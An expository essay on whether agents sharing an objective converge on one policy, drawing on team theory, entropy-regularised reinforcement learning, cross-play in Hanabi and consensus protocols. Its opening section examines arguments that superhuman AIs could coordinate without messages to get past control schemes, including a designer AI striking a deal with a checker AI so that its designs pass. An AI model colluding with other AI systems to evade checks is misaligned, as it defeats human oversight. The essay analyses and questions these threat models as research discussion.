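# Do agents with the same objective converge to the same policy? What consensus theory and learned policies show

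## The claim, and what "same goal" and "same policy" mean

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, such as warehouse robots, game-playing programs or copies of a language model, that act in the same environment. In many of these systems, all the agents have the same objective. Engineers want a network of sensors to agree on one estimate. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from reward, want a team of programs to earn the highest joint score. Writers on AI safety ask whether a large number of advanced AI systems would in effect act as one. People in all of these fields rely on some version of the claim that agents with the same goal and the same data will arrive at the same solution.

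"Solution" here usually means a policy, a rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action or to probabilities over actions. The claim is that one goal leads to one policy. This is true under some conditions and false under others, and people disagree about it partly because they use "same goal" and "same policy" to mean several things.

### Who relies on the claim

The most explicit argument for this claim appears in a forum essay, *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, which argues against trying to control several superhuman AI systems by playing them off against each other. According to the essay, any combination of situation and goals has a correct action, the one most likely to achieve the goals, and deciding well means predicting which action that is. Since there is only one truth to predict, better reasoners make more similar predictions, and in the limit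 they probably think in equivalent ways. Each AI could then predict what the others would do by consulting its own reasoning, and could make deals with them without sending a message. The essay compares this to two suspects who have agreed only to say that they were at a café, but who know each other so well that they invent the same details when the police question them separately.

The claim depends mainly on there being "a correct action". This is roughly true for a lone agent in a fixed environment, except when several actions are equally good. But when an agent's reward depends on what another agent does, the correct action depends on the other's choice, and the other agent faces the same difficulty. The suspects are in this position, since no dish on the café's menu is the right answer until the partner has named one. They can match answers because they have known each other for a long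 time, and better reasoning alone would not have given them that familiarity.

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) makes a related claim, that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent". In its example, an AI that wants staples produces designs, and an AI that wants paperclips checks them. The designer commits to share half the universe with any checker that lets the designs through, and the deal works if the checker can verify the commitment. The two agents have different goals and never need to share a policy, so the example supports a claim about coordination between capable agents, not the claim that one goal produces one policy.

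A more practical version of the claim starts from copying. A company that has trained one model can run many thousands of instances on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the instances should have very similar values and find it easy to work together. A forum question, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, raises doubts about this kind of argument. Similar training may give AIs similar aims, but humans resemble one another even more. Reading another AI's code may help about as much as looking at a colleague's MRI scan, at least until researchers understand neural networks far better. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), from Google DeepMind, goes further. It argues that developers now train agents to treat the world as a fixed, external source of feedback, and that even an extremely capable task solver built this way is unlikely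 to cooperate, because deploying such systems changes the world they learned from. The paper describes cooperation as equilibrium selection, the process by which agents settle on one of several stable arrangements, and that seems the right place to look for the difficulty.

### Identical goals that are not shared

In the strict sense, an objective is a function that assigns a number to each outcome. Two agents share an objective when they apply the same function to the same outcomes. A goal such as "gain resources for me" does not define a function until someone specifies who "me" is.

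Suppose two copies of a program with this goal have to divide ten units of something. A split of seven and three is worth 7 to copy A and 3 to copy B, and each further unit for A leaves one fewer for B. The copies therefore have directly opposed objectives despite their identical source code. The same holds for two copies of a reward-maximising program that each receive their own reward signal, because the two signals are different physical quantities. To conclude that copies pursue the same outcome, we need an extra premise about whom the goal refers to.

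*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* illustrates that AIs can share weights without sharing an objective, and vice versa. One model can play the red, blue and green players in a board game while its developers reward each colour separately, so the three players have the same weights but different objectives. Developers could also let Claude and GPT, language models from rival companies, take turns in one conversation and train them as if they were a single player, which would give them the same objective but different weights. Two instances of one model could share both weights and objective but see different information, for example if they worked on different parts of a mathematics problem and received reward only if their combined effort solved it.

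How far "me" extends is an open question for language models. *The Artificial Self* argues that one can coherently draw the boundary around the running instance, the model or the persona, and that different models tend towards different choices. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* considers a model that seeks reward for its own sake. If it cares only about reward in the current training episode, its goal refers to itself in the narrow sense, as a single instance. When several such instances work on one codebase and each earns reward for its own subtask, an instance loses out by helping another. If the model cares about reward for every instance with the same weights, the copies share an objective. Among near-future systems that seek reward, the post tentatively puts 55 per cent on the narrow version. Alex Meinke objects that an agent that dispatches sub-agents of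 itself has an incentive to identify with its other instances, and expects current training to contain substantially more of this than of contests between agents. Both views are guesses about training pressures, and neither justifies assuming that copies share an objective by default.

### Policies, teams and training runs

The usual formal model of a team with a shared objective is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The version in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) has a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions and a set of possible observations for each agent. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted. The whole team receives a single reward at each step, for at most $H$ steps. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards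 count.

Each agent $i$ has a local policy $\pi_i$, which maps the history of its own observations and actions to probabilities over its next action. The joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ is the collection of all the local policies, and its value is the expected return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R_t\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$. A Dec-POMDP with a single step and nothing to observe is a simple common-payoff game: everyone acts once and everyone receives the same number.

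Agents with the same policy can still act differently because they observe different things. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a rescue problem in which a victim is behind one of two doors. Each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is right with probability 0.8, and both follow the rule "enter the door your signal points to". The signals disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the same rule then sends the rescuers to different doors. Whether they should follow this rule depends on the penalty for splitting up. If splitting up scores −20, following the signals averages −0.4, and the rescuers do better (an average of 0) by ignoring their signals and always entering one fixed door. If splitting up scores only −2, following the signals is better, with an average of 5.36.

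Training adds another source of difference. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one training run, so runs with different seeds are independent attempts at the same problem. In self-play, the agents of a team learn together, and the self-play return is what that team earns. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, gave the name cross-play to the practice of pairing agents from separately trained teams. For two players and two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the cross-play return averages over who takes which role:

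$$J_{XP}(\pi, \pi') = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_1, \pi'_2) + J(\pi'_1, \pi_2)\right].$$

The two measures can differ widely. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expected Return Symmetries* that self-play often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents that trained together. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it helps only if the partner uses it too.

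### A game with two best answers

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a game small enough to check by hand. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
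| **Play 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Play 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two deterministic joint policies reach the highest possible return of 2. In one, both players always choose action 1, and in the other, both always choose action 2. Independent training runs can end at either, and each such run has solved the problem as posed. But a player who learned to choose action 1 and a player who learned to choose action 2 earn −2 together. In a large population split evenly between the two conventions, a random pairing matches half the time, so the average cross-play return is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. Players who always choose the third action earn 1 with certainty.

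If a share $s$ of the population plays action 1 and the rest play action 2, the average return is $2(2s-1)^2$, which exceeds the safe return of 1 only when more than about 85 per cent of the population plays the same action. For a single player whose partner plays action 1 with probability $q$ and action 2 otherwise, the expected return from action 1 is $2q - 2(1-q) = 4q - 2$, which beats the safe action only if $q$ is above three quarters. So a player who knows the objective exactly and reasons without error still needs more than 75 per cent confidence in which action the partner will play. The payoff table gives no basis for that confidence, because it stays the same when the names of actions 1 and 2 are swapped.

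A policy that does not depend on such interchangeable labels is symmetry-equivariant. In this game that means giving actions 1 and 2 equal probability, say $a$ each. If both players do so, the wins and losses on the first two actions cancel and the expected return is $1 - 4a^2$, which is highest when $a = 0$. Always playing the third action is therefore the best that players can do without favouring a label. (Forkel and colleagues also show that a training term that rewards randomness, if it is strong enough, removes the split between runs in this game.)

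The safe outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, because if the partner plays action 3, every reply earns 1, and neither player gains by changing alone. Garrido-Merchán proves that every optimal joint policy in a common-payoff task is a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium need not be optimal, and its value can fall arbitrarily far below the optimum. Agents with the same objective can therefore settle on joint policies with quite different values.

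A central planner could avoid this problem by picking either optimum and instructing both players. The problem also does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) notes that all optimal policies in these games are interchangeable against optimal opponents. The success of self-play in chess, Go and poker is therefore weak evidence for the claim when agents share a payoff.

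### Five kinds of sameness

Two agents can match in five ways, from strongest to weakest: they can have the same parameters, the same policy, the same action in a given situation, compatible policies, or only the same return.

Identical parameters give identical probabilities for identical inputs, but different parameters can do so too. For example, reordering the units inside a neural network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the behaviour. Two agents that share a random policy may still act differently. In the game above, two copies that each toss a fair coin between actions 1 and 2 mismatch half the time and average 0. Acting the same way in one situation is a still weaker form of agreement, because the agents may act differently in the next.

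Policies are compatible when teams can swap members without lowering their returns, so that cross-play returns equal self-play returns. *ConventionPlay* (2026) formalises a convention as a set of policies any two of which cooperate successfully, and compares conventions to languages. English speakers form one set, French speakers form another, and a bilingual belongs to both. Two English speakers need not say the same things. *Do LLMs Beat Nash* (2026) reports that copies of one language model tend to pick the same prominent action, which hurts in tasks where the players need to choose differently. The ranking from strong to weak is therefore strict only in tasks that reward matching.

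Equal returns are the weakest evidence that two policies are the same. Both conventions in the 3-by-3 game earn 2, so a researcher who looked only at scores would see two successful runs and miss the conflict between them.

The forum arguments fall at different points on this scale. If perfect reasoners always find an optimum, they will get equal returns in self-play, but they will be compatible only if their optima fit together. The argument from copies starts at the strong end, with identical parameters, but it still requires the model to settle on one convention across instances and roles. When Hayler and colleagues told language models that their partner was an identical instance of themselves, the models coordinated worse than before.

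Five mechanisms could carry agents from a shared objective to some form of sameness:

- With a unique optimum, agents that each find the best joint policy must all have found the same one.
- When agents average over a network, each repeatedly moves its value towards those of its neighbours until the differences die out.
- Agents that exchange tentative decisions can revise their plans in response to one another until the plans fit a common cost.
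- Shared training gives all agents one set of weights, or one joint learning history, and with it whatever convention that training happened to find.
- Common prior knowledge lets agents that never communicate choose the same option, provided they all know a fact that singles it out and know that the others know it too.

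## When a shared objective has only one optimal policy

Agents with the same objective most simply arrive at the same policy when that objective has only one optimal policy, because then it doesn't matter how they reason or where they started learning. But many objectives have more than one optimal policy, even for an agent acting alone.

### One agent, many optimal policies

Suppose a walker on a grid must reach a point two steps to the right and two steps up, and loses one point of reward per step. The best possible return is −4. The two steps to the right can fall anywhere among the four, so there are six shortest routes, and the objective does not favour any of them.

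The general model is a Markov decision process, in which one agent sees the full state $s$, picks an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The highest expected return from each state, $V^*(s)$, satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right].$$

With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, only one function satisfies this equation, because applying the right-hand side to any two different candidates brings them closer together. The optimal value function is therefore unique, but there can be more than one optimal policy, since several actions can reach the maximum in the same state.

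In the walk, right and up are equally good at four of the grid points, so there are $2^4 = 16$ deterministic optimal policies but only six routes. Two walkers can therefore take the same route every day and still have different policies, if those policies differ only at points neither walker visits.

These ties do not harm a lone agent. The walker can take its first step from one optimal policy and its second from another, and still arrive in four steps. Teams cannot safely mix policies this way, because one agent's action from one optimal joint policy may clash with a partner's action from another.

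Exact ties may be rare when rewards are messy numbers, but near-ties have much the same effect. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.9, and agents estimate each value with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1. About 24 per cent of agents will rank the actions in the wrong order, and two agents will disagree about the better action 36 per cent of the time, but the average loss of reward is only 0.024. If the gap between the actions is 0.01, two agents disagree about half the time and the average loss is below 0.005. Disagreement is therefore most common when the choice barely affects reward, which makes it hard to detect from the agents' scores.

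### A reward for randomness

One way to get a unique solution is to change the objective so that the agent also earns something for acting randomly. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$, which is zero when the agent always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. For a single decision with action values $Q(a)$, the agent maximises

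$$\sum_a \pi(a) Q(a) + \alpha H(\pi),$$

where the entropy coefficient $\alpha$, also known as the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth. At the maximum, $Q(a) - \alpha \log \pi(a)$ must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. This gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(b)/\alpha)}.$$

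The solution is unique because entropy is strictly concave, meaning that the average of two different probability distributions has more entropy than the two have on average. If two different policies were both optimal, the policy halfway between them would earn the average of their expected rewards but have more than their average entropy, so it would score higher than both.

For action values of 1 and 0.9 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the odds of choosing the better action are $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ to 1, so the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. An agent that mistakenly thinks the two actions are equally good chooses each with probability 0.5. Without the entropy term, a slightly larger mistake would make the agent always choose the worse action. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (2019) cites a theoretical result that higher temperatures make value-based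 learning more tolerant of errors.

Two agents that both follow the 0.73 and 0.27 rule still pick different actions 39 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the error-prone agents above. Each also earns an average reward of 0.973, less than the 1 it would earn by always choosing the better action.

The argument extends to many steps. A smooth maximum, $\alpha \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation. The equation still has one solution, which now determines the policy as well as the value. However, *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* points out that algorithms of this kind do not generally converge to the optimal policy of the original problem. A common remedy is to lower the temperature $\alpha$ gradually during learning.

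As the entropy weight $\alpha$ goes to zero, the policy can still favor one of two equally good moves. Suppose the walker has taken one step to the right and needs one more right and two up. Going right leaves one shortest route, and going up leaves two. If the entropy bonus counts at every step, going up is worth about $\alpha \log 2$ more because it allows more random choice later. This difference vanishes as $\alpha$ goes to zero, but the policy divides it by $\alpha$, so in the limit the walker goes right with probability 1/3 and up with probability 2/3.

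*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes such preferences by using two temperatures. The agent computes action values at a temperature $\sigma$ and chooses actions at a temperature $\tau$. $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $\tau$, so $\sigma/\tau$ goes to zero. In the walk, the odds of up against right become $2^{\sigma/\tau}$, which tends to 1. The paper proves that, in general, the policy converges to a reference policy restricted to optimal actions. If the reference policy gives all actions equal probability, the limit gives all optimal actions equal probability. A single agent can therefore have a standard choice among its many optimal policies, and any agent that uses the same method and reference policy will converge to it.

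### Teams with a single optimum

Roy Radner published the classic uniqueness result for teams in 1962. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) summarises it as showing that a class of static teams with smooth and strictly convex costs has a globally optimal solution, which is also the only person-by-person optimal one. A team is static if no agent's action affects what another agent observes. "Person-by-person optimal" is team theory's term for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can lower the team's cost by changing alone. A strictly convex cost is equivalent to a strictly concave reward, the same condition that made the entropy-regularised policy unique.

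Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, give conditions under which any joint policy that satisfies each agent's own first-order condition is optimal for the team, and there is only one such policy if the cost is strictly convex. The conditions are that actions are real numbers or vectors, the cost is convex and continuously differentiable in all the actions together, the expected cost has a lower bound, and certain expectations are finite.

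Mahajan and Yüksel's *Team Decision Theory* sketches the proof that a person-by-person optimum is globally optimal. Along a straight line from such a policy to any other joint policy, the initial slope of the expected cost is the sum of the effects of each agent's own change, and each of these is zero. Because the expected cost is convex and starts out flat, it never falls below its starting value. The optimum is also unique. If two joint policies were both optimal, each agent could average the two actions they prescribe for its observation, without knowing what the others observe, and strict convexity would give the averaged policy a lower expected cost than either.

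Here is an example. Two agents want their actions $u_1$ and $u_2$ to add up to a hidden number $x$, and large actions are costly:

$$c = (u_1 + u_2 - x)^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2.$$

The number $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each agent's signal is $x$ plus independent normal noise, also of variance 1. An agent's best guess of both $x$ and its partner's signal is half its own signal. If the partner multiplies its signal by $k$, the best reply is to multiply one's own by $(1-k)/4$, so each agent's rule is the best reply to the other's when both multiply by $1/5$. The cost is strictly convex, so this is the only optimal joint policy. If two engineers each solved this problem and programmed one agent, without communicating, the pair would still follow the optimal policy.

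Without the penalty on large actions, $u_1^2 + u_2^2$, the cost is still convex but not strictly convex, because raising one action and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Each agent should now multiply its signal by 1/3, and then agent 1 can add any constant $t$ if agent 2 subtracts the same constant. Every choice of $t$ is optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal policies. If one engineer assumes $t$ and the other assumes $t'$, the expected cost rises by $(t - t')^2$. Adding back even a small penalty on large actions makes the optimum unique again.

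The theorem does not cover teams in which one agent's action changes what another sees. An agent in such a team can use its actions as signals, and this can destroy convexity. The standard example is Witsenhausen's counterexample, a problem with two agents, normally distributed variables and a quadratic cost. The first agent sees a random number exactly and can shift it, at a cost. The second agent sees the shifted number through noise and tries to cancel it. Each shift changes both the size of the number and how easily the second agent can read it. An optimal solution exists, but it is not linear, and Gupta and colleagues report that nobody knows its explicit form. (If agents pass on what they knew when they acted, many such problems reduce to static ones.)

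The theorem also fails when agents choose from a short list of actions, because there is nothing halfway between action 1 and action 2. Choosing at random does not create a midpoint. In the 3-by-3 game, where matching on either of the first two actions scores 2 and mismatching on them scores −2, players who each toss their own coin to choose between the two average 0. They would need to see the same coin toss to play each convention half the time and still match. Yüksel and Saldi show more generally that the set of behaviours a team can produce without such a shared coin is usually not convex.

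A finite team problem can still have a unique optimum, depending on its payoffs. Mahajan and Yüksel give an example with two agents and three possible states of the world, in which one pair of rules achieves the lowest loss in every state. Raising the payoff for matching on action 1 from 2 to 2.1 would give the 3-by-3 game a unique optimum.

But near-ties matter here. Suppose each player estimates the payoffs of the two conventions with independent errors of standard deviation 0.1, as in the earlier example, and chooses the one with the higher estimate. The players again disagree 36 per cent of the time, but each disagreement now lowers their return by about 4 points, compared with 0.1 for the lone agent. Their average return is about 0.6, well below the 1 they could have got from the safe third action. The unique optimum helps them only if their estimates are accurate enough to identify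 it, or if they work from the same data and therefore make the same mistakes.

### Choosing among several optimal joint policies

Boutilier, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), assumes that all agents see the full state and receive the same reward. Each agent can therefore solve the whole problem as if one planner controlled everyone, and they all compute the same values. If a state has only one optimal joint action, the agents carry it out by each doing their own part. They need to coordinate their choices only in states with several optimal joint actions.

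Suppose two robots carry a sofa along the grid walk, and the sofa moves only if both push in the same direction. At the four points where right and up tie, the robots may push in different directions and waste a step. At all other points, only one direction makes progress, so they don't need to coordinate their choice.

Boutilier discusses two remedies. A designer can impose a convention by ranking the agents and their actions in an order that everyone knows, and having the agents take the highest-ranked optimum. With "right before up", the robots deliver the sofa in four steps. The agents can also learn a convention. At each tied point, the robots push at random among the directions that could be optimal until the sofa moves, then repeat the direction that worked whenever they return there. They waste one push on average the first time they reach a tied point, and they pass 2.5 tied points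 on an average trip, so the first delivery takes about 6.5 steps and later ones take four.

Learning works well for this pair of robots, but they reach their convention by chance. Another pair may have learned to start by going up. If one robot from each pair is put together and both stick to what they learned, the sofa never leaves its starting point, even though both pairs solved the same problem with the same information.

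### One policy from every starting point

In a paper that first appeared in November 2025, Forkel and colleagues found conditions under which training leads every such team to the same joint policy. They do this by making the entropy coefficient $\alpha$ large.

The setting is a Dec-POMDP with finitely many states, actions, observations and steps. Each agent has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for every action after every history that it could observe, and turns these numbers into probabilities by the exponential formula above. Training moves all the logits $\theta$ in the direction

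$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_t))\right],$$

where $J$ is the self-play return and $\tau_t$ stands for the agents' histories at step $t$. According to the theorem, there is a finite threshold above which this process has exactly one resting point, and it reaches that point from any start. The policy there is symmetry-equivariant, and teams from different runs can swap members without any loss.

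The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered training with finite steps and noisy gradients, which is how people train agents in practice, but the proof for that case contained a mistake. The authors withdrew that proof but still conjecture that the result is true.

At a resting point, every agent's policy satisfies

$$\pi_i(a \mid \tau_i) \propto \exp\left(Q^i_\pi(a \mid \tau_i)/\alpha\right).$$

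This looks like the solution for a single agent, except that the action values $Q^i_\pi$ depend on the partners' actions, and the partners' policies depend on agent $i$. A convention can therefore sustain itself, with each player favouring action 1 because the other does.

We can calculate when this happens in the 3-by-3 game. Suppose both players give actions 1 and 2 the same probability $a$, and one player begins to favour action 1 slightly. Under the formula, the partner's best response is to favour action 1 too, $4a/\alpha$ times as strongly. If this factor is above 1, the players amplify each other's preference until they reach one of the two conventions, and if it is below 1, the preference fades. The factor equals 1 at $\alpha \approx 1.10$, where $a$ is about 0.27. This fits the experiments of Forkel and colleagues, in which the threshold was between 1.0 and 1.2.

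Just above the threshold, the players still choose action 1 or 2 more than half the time and earn only about 0.7. But action 3 has the highest probability, at around 0.45, so if the players always take their most probable action after training, they both play action 3 and earn the full safe return of 1. Forkel and colleagues call this step greedification, and most of their practical results depend on it.

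The proof for the general case begins with infinite $\alpha$, where reward no longer matters and the only resting point is the policy that gives all actions equal probability. Near this point, the entropy term pulls the logits back towards it from every direction. By the implicit function theorem, adding a very small amount of reward shifts the resting point slightly but cannot create a second one nearby, and the logits are still pulled towards it. There are no resting points far away either, because rewards are bounded. When $\alpha$ is large, the entropy term outweighs them at any large logit and brings it back into the region near the centre. Every run therefore enters this region and ends at the same point. This point must also be symmetric, because swapping interchangeable labels turns a resting point into another resting point, and since there is only one, the swap leaves it unchanged.

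The theorem depends on an entropy term that rewards randomness in the choices an agent faces, but not reaching situations where more randomness will be possible later. The more familiar maximum-entropy objective, which adds total expected entropy to the return, rewards both, and the theorem fails for it. Forkel and colleagues show this by changing the 3-by-3 game so that players who match on action 1 or on action 2 enter an extra round with ten actions that all give no reward. If both players choose uniformly at random in the first round, their total expected entropy is about 3.2. If both choose action 1 nine times out of ten, it is about 4.5, because they usually reach the extra round, where they can randomize over ten actions. Action 2 would work just as well, so the objective has two separate maxima, and raising $\alpha$ strengthens the incentive to settle on one of them. The two versions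 of the entropy term are equivalent in games with a single round.

### Hanabi and the effect of entropy in practice

Forkel and colleagues tested the prediction on neural networks, to which the theorem does not strictly apply. They used independent PPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent improves its policy from its own observations. The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. The table gives average scores after greedification for networks with memory of past observations. Low entropy means an entropy coefficient of 0.01, and high entropy means 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

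| Players | Self-play, low entropy | Cross-play, low entropy | Self-play, high entropy | Cross-play, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With low entropy, teams play almost perfectly among themselves, but groups of four or five players from separate runs score close to zero. High entropy removes nearly all of this gap between self-play and cross-play for two to four players, and lowers self-play scores by less than 0.3 points. With five players, a gap of about two points remains, which a different network design reduces to 0.14. For two players, the cross-play score of 24.45 beats the previous record of 24.30, set by a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions.

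These averages come from only four training runs per setting, or five with five players. The low-entropy scores seem to depend a lot on which runs one happens to get. Another table in the same paper lists a two-player cross-play score of 22.78 for what look like the same settings that gave 15.45 here. The high-entropy scores are much steadier, as one would expect if all the runs are converging to the same policy.

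Cross-play also depended on $\lambda$, a parameter that controls how far learning relies on the critic, a second network that estimates future reward. With the entropy coefficient at 0.05 and $\lambda$ at 0.9, two-player cross-play was 24.48. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.5, which makes learning rely more on the critic, reduced cross-play to 7.94 but hardly changed self-play. The paper's explanation is that an inaccurate critic may assign a higher value to one of two equivalent actions and so bias the policy towards it. The theorem needs exact gradients to rule out this kind of error.

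Networks that saw only the latest observation also needed a much higher entropy coefficient than networks with memory, perhaps because they have to encode more information in each hint and so depend more on special conventions. Agents trained with different coefficients were almost perfectly compatible if both coefficients were high and close together. Independent developers would therefore have to agree on the general approach but not on an exact value.

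In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together, cross-play also caught up with self-play as entropy rose, and in some kitchens it kept improving up to an entropy coefficient of 0.5. But in Yokai, a cooperative card game that relies on memory and hints, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when entropy was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

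### When the single policy is a poor one

A small signalling game shows how this can happen. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can send "on" or "off" without losing points, show Bob the animal and lose 3 points, or end the game with a sure reward of 1. Bob can also decline to guess, which adds 1 point. A code such as "on for cat, off for dog" earns the highest return, 10, but so does the opposite code, and players with opposite codes score −10. The best policy that does not depend on an arbitrary code is to show the animal, which earns 7. Forkel and colleagues found that agents trained with entropy coefficients from 8.1 to 8.5 learned this policy, after greedification.

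They then raised the penalty for showing the animal from 3 points to 8. Showing it is still the best symmetric policy, with a return of 2, but the agents no longer learned it. Strong entropy makes Bob unreliable even after he sees the animal. At a coefficient of 8.3, he guesses correctly only about 70 per cent of the time under the exponential formula, which brings in 6.6 points on average. That makes up for a penalty of 3 but not 8, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point. Taking Bob's most probable action after training would make him reliable again, but by then Alice has learned not to show the animal. With less entropy, the agents go back to inventing codes, so no setting leads to the policy that returns 2.

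The same thing can happen without any signalling. In another game from the paper, two players earn 3 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, 2 if both choose action 3, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who chooses almost at random, action 1 earns about 1 on average and action 3 only about 0.67, so with strong entropy both players learn to rank the first two actions equally and above the third. After greedification, they pick between actions 1 and 2 at random, match half the time and earn 1.5 on average. They could have earned 2 by always playing action 3.

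## How consensus protocols bring agents to one value

Agents that can exchange messages can agree even without a unique optimum. If each agent holds a number and repeatedly moves it a little towards its neighbours' numbers, the numbers usually settle at one value. Engineers call such a rule a consensus protocol, and use it to combine sensor readings, share work between processors and keep vehicles in formation. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) dates the formal study of the problem to the 1960s, when it began with groups of experts who had to reach a joint opinion.

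Researchers know fairly precisely when these protocols work. The conditions concern which agents receive information from which others, how much weight they give it, and how often they receive it. None of these conditions involves a goal.

### The linear protocol

Let $x_i$ be the number that agent $i$ holds, and let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that it gives to agent $j$, which is zero if it receives nothing from $j$. In continuous time, each agent's number changes at the rate

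$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}(x_j - x_i).$$

In discrete time, the agents update in rounds, with a step size $\varepsilon$:

$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + \varepsilon \sum_j a_{ij}\,\bigl(x_j(k) - x_i(k)\bigr).$$

Suppose three agents stand in a line, with agent 2 linked to agents 1 and 3, which are not linked to each other. All weights are 1, the step size is 0.25, and the agents start at 0, 3 and 9. Agents 1 and 3 each move a quarter of the way towards agent 2's starting value, reaching 0.75 and 7.5. Agent 2 starts 3 above agent 1 and 6 below agent 3, so it rises by a quarter of 6 − 3, to 3.75.

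| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Gap between agents 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 3.94 | 6.56 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 3.98 | 5.91 | 3.80 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 4.01 | 0.03 |

The agents approach 4, the average of their starting numbers. Both ends of each link use the same weight, so whatever one agent gains through the link, the other loses, and the total stays at 12. If the same three agents start at 0, 3 and 0, they approach 1 instead.

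### Why disagreement dies out, and how fast

The graph Laplacian is a matrix that describes the whole network at once. It is $L = D - A$, where $A$ contains the weights $a_{ij}$ and $D$ has the sum of each agent's weights on its diagonal. For the three agents in a line,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The protocol then becomes $\dot{x} = -Lx$ in continuous time and $x(k+1) = (I - \varepsilon L)\,x(k)$ in discrete time, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

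An eigenvector of $L$ is a pattern of numbers that $L$ only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The line has three such patterns. $(1, 1, 1)$ has eigenvalue 0, so agents that already agree stay where they are. $(1, 0, -1)$, in which the two ends disagree, has eigenvalue 1. $(1, -2, 1)$, in which the middle agent disagrees with both ends, has eigenvalue 3. Each round multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \varepsilon\lambda$, so the two kinds of disagreement shrink by factors of 0.75 and 0.25. Starting from 0, 3 and 9, the numbers after $k$ rounds are

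$$4\,(1,1,1) \;-\; 4.5 \times 0.75^k\,(1,0,-1) \;+\; 0.5 \times 0.25^k\,(1,-2,1).$$

The last term soon becomes negligible, and the gap between the ends shrinks by a quarter every round. Agents that start at 0, 3 and 0 have none of the slower pattern, so they reach their agreed value much sooner.

The same reasoning works for any connected network with two-way links. Let $\delta$ be the vector of each agent's distance from the average. Then

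$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = -2\,\delta^{T} L\,\delta \;\le\; -2\lambda_2 \lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

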